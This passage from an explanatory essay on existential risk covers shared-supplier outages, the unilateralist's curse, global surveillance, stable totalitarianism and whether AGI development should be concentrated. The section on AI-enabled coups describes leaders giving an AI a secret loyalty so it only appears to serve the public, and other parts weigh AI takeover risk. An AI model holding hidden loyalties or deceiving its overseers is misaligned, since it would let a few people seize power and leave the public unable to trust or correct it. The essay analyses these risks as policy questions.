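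Manheim accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if any of three assumptions failed. The first is that at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, will keep trading resilience for efficiency. The second is that growth will not make resources so abundant that people can easily afford robust systems. The third is that engineers will continue to miss some weaknesses. The second assumption conflicts with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies devote a growing share of their output to safety. But they model a planner who acts for everyone, not the self-interested companies Manheim describes.

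Connections can also make people safer. A village that trades can buy food after a bad harvest that might starve an isolated village. Manheim gives good reasons to expect too little spending on resilience, but he does not measure whether modern societies are becoming more fragile overall. His remedy also differs from Bostrom's. Stronger policing would not prevent an accidental collapse, so he recommends looking for hidden weaknesses and investing in technologies that make systems more resilient.

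### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and loads early so it can block attacks during startup. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had been there since February. Earlier tests and updates had let the 21st item match anything, so the software had never needed to read it.

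CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had hit about 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Gorelick (2024) reported that the failure grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 American hospitals, although more than half of the affected services were non-clinical or impossible to classify.

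In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. The estimated losses averaged $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the total. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

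A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. Thousands of organisations owned these machines, but they failed together because they all received the same file. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If the first stage had reached only 1 percent of the affected machines and engineers had noticed the crashes in time to stop the release, about 85,000 computers would have failed.

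### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and data storage to other organisations. Its outage began with DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia. To make the service more reliable, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates the database's internet addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy fell far behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the old list. That left the database with no address, so nothing could make a new connection to it, and the automatic system could not correct the mistake.

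Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other services depended on the database and the trouble spread:

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The database lost its addresses |
| 2:25 am | The addresses were back, but so many servers tried to re-register at once that the system managing them became overloaded |
| 5:28 am | New virtual servers could start again, but a backlog delayed their network settings |
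| 6:52 am | AWS detected that automatic health checks were taking working equipment out of service |
| 2:20 pm | The main outage ended, fourteen and a half hours after it began |

AWS had no established procedure for the overload at 2:25 am, and its engineers tried several remedies before one worked. Some customers in other parts of the world had trouble signing in because the sign-in process relied on systems in Virginia.

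The outage disrupted about 70,000 organisations (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). Snapchat, Venmo and Coinbase were among the affected services (Recamara, *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*). Parametrix estimated that the outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025), less than an eighth of its estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. The cyber risk analysis firm CyberCube expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million. It said that an event of this kind was "well within insurers' expectations" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

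### Dependence on a few AI models and cloud providers

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. It also describes a series of failures at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company told most of its engineers to use the same AI coding agent. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, though Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

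The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, including those in healthcare, finance and education. It adds that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

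A shared weakness limits the protection a business gets from having a second supplier. Suppose the business can switch between two suppliers' models, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the models fail together 0.01 percent of the time. If half of each model's failures come from a weakness they share, they fail together about 0.5 percent of the time, fifty times as often.

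AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that, in their mathematical models, adding more agents does not dilute the risk from a fault in a shared AI model. Agents that use different AI models can also fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but give only their own views, and their numbers are illustrative.

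AI can also fail without stopping. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, imagines a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the lender attracts a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so a system that checks only for outages would not detect the problem. Companies often say that people will take over if the AI fails, but Shelby points out that this works only if the companies keep enough trained staff and have them practise without the AI.

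Financial regulators have begun to oversee the suppliers that many banks share. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Shelby reports that in April 2025 the committee identified a similar risk from dependence on a few suppliers of AI models. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate such companies as critical third parties. The first four were AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight was set to start on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. These companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

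The regime covers only the resilience of services to UK finance and does not limit how many banks may use the same supplier. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first list included no company that mainly develops AI models. The European Union had designated 19 technology firms in November 2025, and Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the two sides have agreed to cooperate on oversight.

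The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object that this threshold could miss a smaller model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure.

### Are large suppliers safer?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) that societies should shrink their most dangerous targets instead of relying on protecting them. He was concerned about large stores of hazardous chemicals, large populations in places exposed to floods and storms, and the concentration of critical infrastructure in a few companies. He thought organisations and regulators would always make mistakes, so some disasters would happen despite every precaution. A leak from a small store of chlorine does less harm than one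 from a large store, whether a storm, an accident or a terrorist causes it, so keeping stores small helps even if nobody can predict the cause.

Defenders of large suppliers reply that these companies can afford better engineers, constant monitoring and several backup sites. Ten hospitals that left AWS would have to do this work themselves and might do it less well. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* offers some support, since it found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those with cloud-based systems. But Parametrix sells insurance for cloud services, and recovery after one faulty security update is weak evidence of how often cloud services fail.

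In the earlier hospital example, the reliability required of the shared supplier depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every failure does the same harm, the shared supplier is the better choice as long as its failure rate is below 1 percent. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the supplier has to be about nine times as reliable as the separate systems. If a disaster happens whenever four or more hospitals fail, it has to be about 5,000 times as reliable. A large supplier can therefore reduce everyday losses while making rare disasters more likely.

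Large suppliers also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee observe that a shared model can become a more valuable target as more organisations use it, even if attacking it costs no more. Suppose breaking into a supplier costs $10 million, and an attacker gains $10,000 from each customer. Attacking a supplier with 100 customers would lose money, but attacking one with 10,000 would be profitable even if better defences made the attack five times as expensive.

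Splitting up a large supplier does not help much if the smaller suppliers all run the same software, as CrowdStrike's customers did. A large supplier can also divide its own systems. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. The number of companies in a market is therefore only a rough guide to how many services could fail from the same cause.

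### What would make a collapse permanent?

Neither outage was close to an existential catastrophe. AWS restored most services within a day, and nearly all of CrowdStrike's customers had recovered within ten days. The failures did not destroy the computers or injure the engineers who repaired them, and most of the economy kept working during the repairs.

Manheim thinks failures would lead to collapse only if three conditions held. Societies would have to depend on complex systems that they could not replace with simpler ones. Breakdowns would have to be rare enough for people to build systems far more complex than they could maintain or replace in time. Finally, failures would have to spread from one system to another or share a cause. Even then, the collapse could be temporary. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or prevented the survivors from ever rebuilding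 a civilisation with good prospects.

Repair might be very slow if the systems needed one another to restart. Power companies need communications to coordinate a restart, and phone networks need electricity. This happened on a small scale in the AWS outage, when engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could fix the rest. In a worldwide breakdown, people would also need food, fuel and medicine while they worked. A city with two weeks of food can survive a three-day interruption to deliveries, but if the interruption lasted three months, many of the people who could make repairs would leave or die, which would delay the repairs further.

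Even a disaster on that scale might not be permanent. Survivors could use books, tools and scrap metal to start again with a much simpler economy. Rebuilding would become impossible only if they permanently lost essential knowledge or resources, or if another danger kept setting them back or killed them while they were weak. Manheim's examples of irreversible change include scrapped production lines and old software that will not run on new computers. These examples show that a society may be unable to return to the technology of ten years earlier at short notice, but not that its descendants could never rebuild over several centuries.

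The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on the chance of recovery. Suppose a worldwide collapse has a 10 percent chance of happening this century. If survivors had a 99 percent chance of eventually recovering, the collapse would add 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, about the same as Ord's upper limit for natural extinction risk. If they had only a 50 percent chance, it would add 5 points. We cannot learn from outages that last a few days which figure is closer to the truth.

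AI agents could make a shared failure harder to reverse, because a faulty agent may take harmful actions instead of stopping. Engineers can restart a crashed control system, but they cannot recall a pathogen that an agent has helped to release. In Nagaraj and Lee's models, detecting a fault does not prevent irreversible harm, and the only effective protection is to remove the dangerous ability or the shared dependence beforehand. A common fault could cause an existential catastrophe without a slow collapse of infrastructure, but only if people had given the agents access to something capable of irreversible global harm.

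## Whether one controller is safer than many

One way to keep people from using a technology for irreversible global harm is to let a single organisation control it. In the hospital example, patients could get care as long as some hospitals kept working, so a shared supplier made the worst outcome far more likely. With dangerous technologies, a single controller can be safer than many. If ten laboratories hold a virus that could start a pandemic, everyone is safe only while all ten contain it.

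### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten actors could each release something disastrous, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that releasing it would do good. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one gets it wrong. With 50 actors, that chance is 64 percent. For N actors who each have a chance p of making the mistake, it is

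1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when many actors can each start a project, a harmful one can go ahead even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In the paper's model, all the actors want to serve the common good. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

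The strength of the curse depends on how bad the project is compared with the errors people make in judging it. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and measures harm in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the size of a typical error:

| True harm | Chance that one actor goes ahead | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | practically 100% |
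| 2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |

The unilateralist's curse is worst when many people can act and the danger is hard to see. It is weaker when people make the same mistakes. If ten actors all rely on the same flawed study, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the risk will stay close to that of a single actor.

None of this shows that one actor should be in charge. If the original ten held a majority vote and obeyed it, a wrong release would require at least six of them to make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, the chance would be about one in 80 million, compared with 2 percent for a single controller. Shared errors would make the chance much higher, but a vote would usually still do at least as well as one actor deciding alone.

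Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting or deferring to existing laws or customs as remedies. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Actors who cannot communicate can each demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one version of the model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common belief that agents are subject to the curse simply because they act independently.

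These remedies require everyone to comply, whereas a monopoly works even if the other nine would have ignored the vote, because they do not have the technology.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten governments must all approve a good safety measure, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the measure has an 18 percent chance of failing. Requiring unanimity is therefore sensible when deciding whether to release something dangerous, but it works poorly when deciding whether to adopt defences against it.

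One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Another LessWrong post argues that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars used to be so deferential that a bias towards acting alone may have helped, whereas modern science rewards originality. How many mavericks a society can tolerate also depends on how much harm their mistakes could do. It can tolerate many in journalism because it can survive a misguided leak, but it might not survive even one in virology.

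### Fewer racers and fewer targets

Concentrating control may also make developers more careful. A company with a rival three months behind it will be reluctant to spend six months on safety tests, while a company without rivals can take its time. The risk of theft also grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance per year of losing an AI model to thieves, the chance that at least one of them does in a given year is about 40 percent. Enforcement is easier too, since inspectors can watch one site much more closely than a thousand.

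These arguments favor having very few developers, but limiting their number does not help if anyone can make a dangerous technology at home. For that case, Bostrom considered measures that would apply to everyone.

### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks two capacities would together protect against most of the devastating inventions covered by his vulnerable world hypothesis. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

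Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates preventive policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what they are doing, and if something looks suspicious, an officer watches the live video and can send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output.

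The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom's rough minimum for the number of people whom no punishment would deter is 8,000. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts, eight attacks would succeed. For a 99 percent chance of stopping every attack, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Policing that strict would also catch many innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

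The second capacity is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, policing laboratories in almost every country would not be enough, because the attack could come from the one that refused. States may also have reasons to use a weapon themselves, which better domestic policing would not prevent. A world institution could prohibit such weapons and inspect everyone. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a sufficiently dominant superpower could also fill this role.

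Bostrom doubts that there would be time to create such powers after the danger appeared. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, and a new weapon might spread in much less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty.

Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of both capacities, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He does not recommend either one, and leaves open whether the reasons for them outweigh the reasons against. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, a world government would expose people to its dangers while giving them very little protection.

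### Totalitarian rule without an end

The worst of those dangers is a world government that oppresses everyone and never falls, as in Ord's "world in chains". Totalitarian states killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum. They typically ended through war, resistance or failed succession.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks what might stop those things from happening. He thinks succession matters most. After Stalin died, for example, Khrushchev relaxed the system Stalin had built. A regime could try to choose only true believers as successors. But in a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan argues that while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their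 faith in the system.

A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours to learn from, envy or lose a war to. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists other changes that Caplan thinks could prolong totalitarian rule, including better surveillance, technology that controls behaviour and longer lives for leaders.

Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 1 percent chance per year of falling to war, 0.6 percent to a bad succession and 0.4 percent to resistance. It would last about 50 years on average. Without foreign enemies, the average would rise to 100 years. If a leader who does not age and total surveillance then cut the remaining risk to 0.1 percent per year, it would rise to 1,000. The medical advances that people now alive hope to get from an early superintelligence could therefore also keep a dictator in power.

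In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more (Econlib 2008). Spread evenly, this is about 0.005 percent a year, a twentieth of the common 0.1 percent estimate for existential risk. This low figure does not by itself justify accepting a world government in exchange for safety from other dangers, because it includes all the futures in which no world government forms. If there were a 25 percent chance of one forming, Caplan's figure would imply a 20 percent chance that it turned into a lasting tyranny. Caplan regards any movement towards world government as the great political danger.

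His 5 percent is a guess, as he admits, and a regime that lasts a thousand years is not necessarily permanent. But two of the main conditions under which he expects tyranny to last, universal surveillance and a single world authority, are Bostrom's remedies, so the argument is still a serious problem for them.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Such a regime could also arise without a world government. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

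If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, someone almost certainly will. If ten people can carry it out with the help of AI, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 percent. The unilateralist's curse works in the public's favor here, because a single dissenter is enough to stop the plot, but automation removes most of the potential dissenters.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis by Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several ways in which concentrated development would make a coup easier. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A single project could keep its most capable systems to itself, because it would have no competitors to match and no commercial pressure to sell them. Its leaders could also give an AI a secret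 loyalty to them, so that it only appeared to serve the public. Experts at a rival company might notice, but with only one project there would be few independent experts.

Power could also concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explores the possibility that, if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The number of projects would then matter less than whether the others could keep up with the leader. Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, which would limit its lead.

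### Should there be one Western AGI project?

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into one project, often under the US government. Forethought's researchers compared this with having several projects:

| Factor | Why one project might be safer | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No Western rivals to beat | Regulation could slow separate projects, and rivals also compete to look safe |
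| Racing with China | Pooled chips could give the US a longer lead and time to pause | China might pool its own chips, and bureaucracy could slow the project |
| Theft | Fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them | A bigger prize would attract more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | Good rules could require the project to sell access and accept oversight | The project could ignore those rules once it was powerful enough |

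Speeding up American AI could reduce racing, because a country with a two-year lead could pause for a year and still be ahead, which a six-month lead would not allow. This works only if the lead grows, and China might respond to a merger of American AI projects by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, or by trying harder to steal the technology. Even with a longer lead, an American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

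Forethought argues that a single well-protected project would probably stop criminals and weaker states from stealing its models, but that China has the skill to overcome strong defences and would have more reason to try. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China. A large enough merged project could even be easier to break into, since more staff and buildings give an attacker more ways in.

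Concentration of power is the factor the researchers are least uncertain about. Competing companies have to sell good products cheaply to survive, which gives many people access to powerful AI. A law might require a monopoly to offer the same access, but the government could repeal that law, and the monopoly would be very close to the government. If there were fewer projects, each would also have more contact with the president, so the projects and the president would be less able to check each other.

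Their best guess is that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate, though they stress that they could easily be wrong. One reason they give is that they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, which is lower than many estimates. A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 2 percent to 5:

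| Takeover risk with several projects | Chance of avoiding both disasters, several projects | Chance of avoiding both, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 91% |
| 14% | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 69% | 72% |

Someone who thinks AI will probably escape control can reasonably favor a single project, while someone who agrees about everything else but thinks AI will probably stay under control can reasonably oppose one.

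Some supporters of merging AGI developers into a single project say a merger will happen anyway, so the sooner people design a good one, the better. Some researchers disagree that it is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government worried about security could use defence contracts instead of taking over the whole industry.

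They also think that how good or bad a version of either arrangement is matters more than whether there is one project or several. One of their suggestions combines the two arrangements. A central project would do only the initial training and safety testing of the most powerful models, then share access to models nearly as good with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would avoid a race to train the largest model and still give customers a choice. The plan depends on somebody being able to keep the central project within its limits.

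Several governments could run an AGI project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines such a collaboration. A project that answered to many countries would be harder for one leader to take over. But if each government had a veto, the project might be unable to respond to an emergency.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose concentration for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would not keep it from dangerous users for long and would leave society badly prepared when it spread. They call such restriction nonproliferation, after the policy of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

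Nuclear nonproliferation relies on controlling enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. The methods for building capable models are widely known, and the cost of training keeps falling. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the AI available to the public is at most a few months behind the most capable systems. To widen that gap, governments would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps paid access to other models. Each advance in capability would create pressure for further controls.

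Nonproliferation is also brittle because it depends on one barrier. A leaked model or a cheaper training method could suddenly break that barrier, leaving people who had relied on it with few other defences. Meanwhile, more applications would run on the same few models and share their weaknesses, just as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to study the models' safety.

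Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Their idea of resilience includes measures taken before any harm occurs, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for hospitals and power companies in finding software faults. They favour screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, since an attacker needs more than information. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

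Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws much faster than any person can have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems and more money to spend. Governments tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but later abandoned most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that defenders did not always have the advantage, and that for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline.

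Governments have neglected resilience even though it sounds uncontroversial. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case, because a policy that depends on society's defences may fail if the American government is too disorganised to build them up.

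In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, when the three founded a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly it has effects. They want a broad set of defences, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

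The restatement makes clear that the case for resilience depends on powerful AI being widely available, not on AI being weak. Kapoor and colleagues expect that availability to continue. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which makes an earlier concession more important. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that some of their measures, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advised governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

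### When attack is cheaper than defence

Resilience works well against attacks that society can survive. If defences stop 99.9 percent of 8,000 attempts to steal hospital records, eight succeed, which is a good result. If the attempts are to release engineered pandemics, the eight that succeed could kill billions of people. The more destructive the weapon, the closer to perfect the defences must be. In the extreme case of a city-destroying bomb made from glass and a battery, no affordable defence would be good enough.

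The cost of defence matters as well as the damage an attack can do. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer for almost nothing. Protecting people from an airborne virus means installing filters in millions of buildings, while the attacker needs only one successful virus. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that in the worst case the risks to the public could far exceed what private incentives would lead anyone to spend on preventing misuse. It too criticises AI safety proposals that rely on brittle control from above.

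Briefly restricting access can improve resilience by giving defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release could provide this head start. They consider Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted model to secure their software, important but insufficient. A few months may be long enough to repair the most important programs but is far too short to clean the air in every school and office, so a brief delay in releasing AI gives much weaker protection against biological weapons.

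For those weapons, restricting materials may be more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's programme includes screening DNA orders, which denies dangerous materials to people who want them. They object to central control of AI, but that objection does not rule out strict control of a physical bottleneck where one exists.

### Correcting and checking the controller

Concentrated control has a strong case where defence is hopeless and a bottleneck exists, but its safety depends on what happens after the controller makes a mistake. In the original example, one controller has a 2 percent chance of wrongly releasing something disastrous, and ten separate actors have an 18 percent chance between them. If the controller makes ten such decisions, its chance of at least one disaster is also 18 percent. The monopoly then no longer looks safe, although it is still safer than ten actors who each make ten decisions,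 whose combined chance is 87 percent.

Now suppose that outsiders catch nine in ten of the controller's mistakes and reverse them before they do serious harm. The chance of disaster over ten decisions falls from 18 percent to 2 percent. Outsiders can reverse a bad licensing rule or an unnecessary ban, but not the release of a virus, and they may be unable to reverse any mistake if the controller has become too powerful to overrule. A controller should therefore need outside approval for anything irreversible, and its powers should expire unless an independent body renews them.

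Outsiders also need to be able to find the mistakes. Inspectors cannot recognise a secretly loyal AI if everyone who understands the technology works for the project that built it. This is a reason to keep several companies or universities capable of studying the most advanced models, even if only one organisation may train them. Secrecy makes the problem harder, since inspectors may need the same details that would help a thief.

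Nuclear inspection shows that an authority can police a technology without owning it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites around the world but has no weapons of its own, so capturing the agency would not give anyone a bomb. Similar bodies could inspect large data centres without training AI models, or oversee DNA suppliers without running laboratories. They would be far less dangerous in the wrong hands than a government that watched everyone. But they could do little about a weapon that people could make from ordinary materials, which is the threat Bostrom proposed universal surveillance to address.

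## What history and forecasts show about science and danger

How much surveillance, expense or delay people should accept depends on how dangerous technology is. Advocates of restraint assume that technology has made existential catastrophe more likely, while advocates of growth assume that wealth and science eventually make people safer. Governments that pay for research also assume that its benefits outweigh its dangers. History provides some evidence about these assumptions, but humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, so people also have to rely on forecasts.

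### The natural rate of extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out which natural extinction rates are hard to reconcile with the time people have already survived. They did not add up known hazards, because any list might omit a danger that nobody has discovered. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, and the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old. With a constant hazard rate, the survival formula gives these chances of lasting so long:

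| Natural extinction risk per year | Chance of lasting 200,000 years | Chance of lasting 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about one in a million | practically 0 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% |

A natural risk as high as 1 in 14,000 a year is therefore almost impossible to believe. The limit of 1 in 870,000 is less secure because it depends on the longer record and treats all human species as one lineage, even though all but ours have died out. It is also an upper limit, so the true rate could be much lower. Other evidence fits these limits. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

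The common estimate for human-made risk, 0.1 percent a year, is 870 times the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. Humanity could hardly have lasted 200,000 years at that rate, so if the estimate is right, most of the danger must be new.

### Why survivors can misread their own record

Historians exist only where humanity has survived, so they will always count zero past extinctions, whether the risk was high or low. The length of the record is more informative than the count. If species on many planets typically went extinct within 1,000 years and took a million years on average to learn to date fossils, with the discovery equally likely in any year, almost all of them would die out first. The few that did date fossils would do so after about 1,000 years on average, because species would rarely last much longer. A species that has survived for 200,000 years is therefore probably not on such a dangerous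 planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled discovery this way and found that survivorship changed their limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two.

This reasoning fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every species that could study its past would then find a long record of survival, however lucky it had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed schedule is implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

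With nuclear weapons, the bigger problem is the short record, since people have lived with them for only about 80 years. Surviving that long rules out only an extinction risk above about 3 percent a year, by the standard behind the limit of 1 in 87,000. That 3 percent threshold is roughly 30 times the common estimate.

### Nuclear near misses

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between a third and a half. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also cite declassified accounts of many accidents and false alarms. These incidents show that a nuclear war could start by mistake, which nobody could learn just from the 80 years without one.

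Nuclear near misses do not show how likely war was. A false alarm that officers correctly dismissed could be evidence of a fragile system or of good safeguards. Suppose there have been twenty serious incidents. If each had a 10 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all twenty would be only 12 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be 82 percent, and with a 0.1 percent chance, 98 percent. The absence of war is therefore some evidence against the 10 percent figure but hardly helps in choosing between the other two. Published estimates vary widely, as this would suggest. Shulman and Thornley cite one that puts the annual risk of a war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent.

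Nuclear war is also much more likely than extinction from nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5 percent and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 percent. Researchers disagree about how far smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests, which would largely determine how many people survive.

Even so, nuclear war would pose a greater extinction risk than natural causes if only a small share of nuclear wars killed everyone. Another estimate puts the risk of war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent a year. If more than about one in 3,300 such wars would cause extinction, the risk from nuclear weapons alone exceeds the limit on natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. Technology has therefore probably raised existential risk, but nobody knows by how much.

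### Does wealth buy safety?

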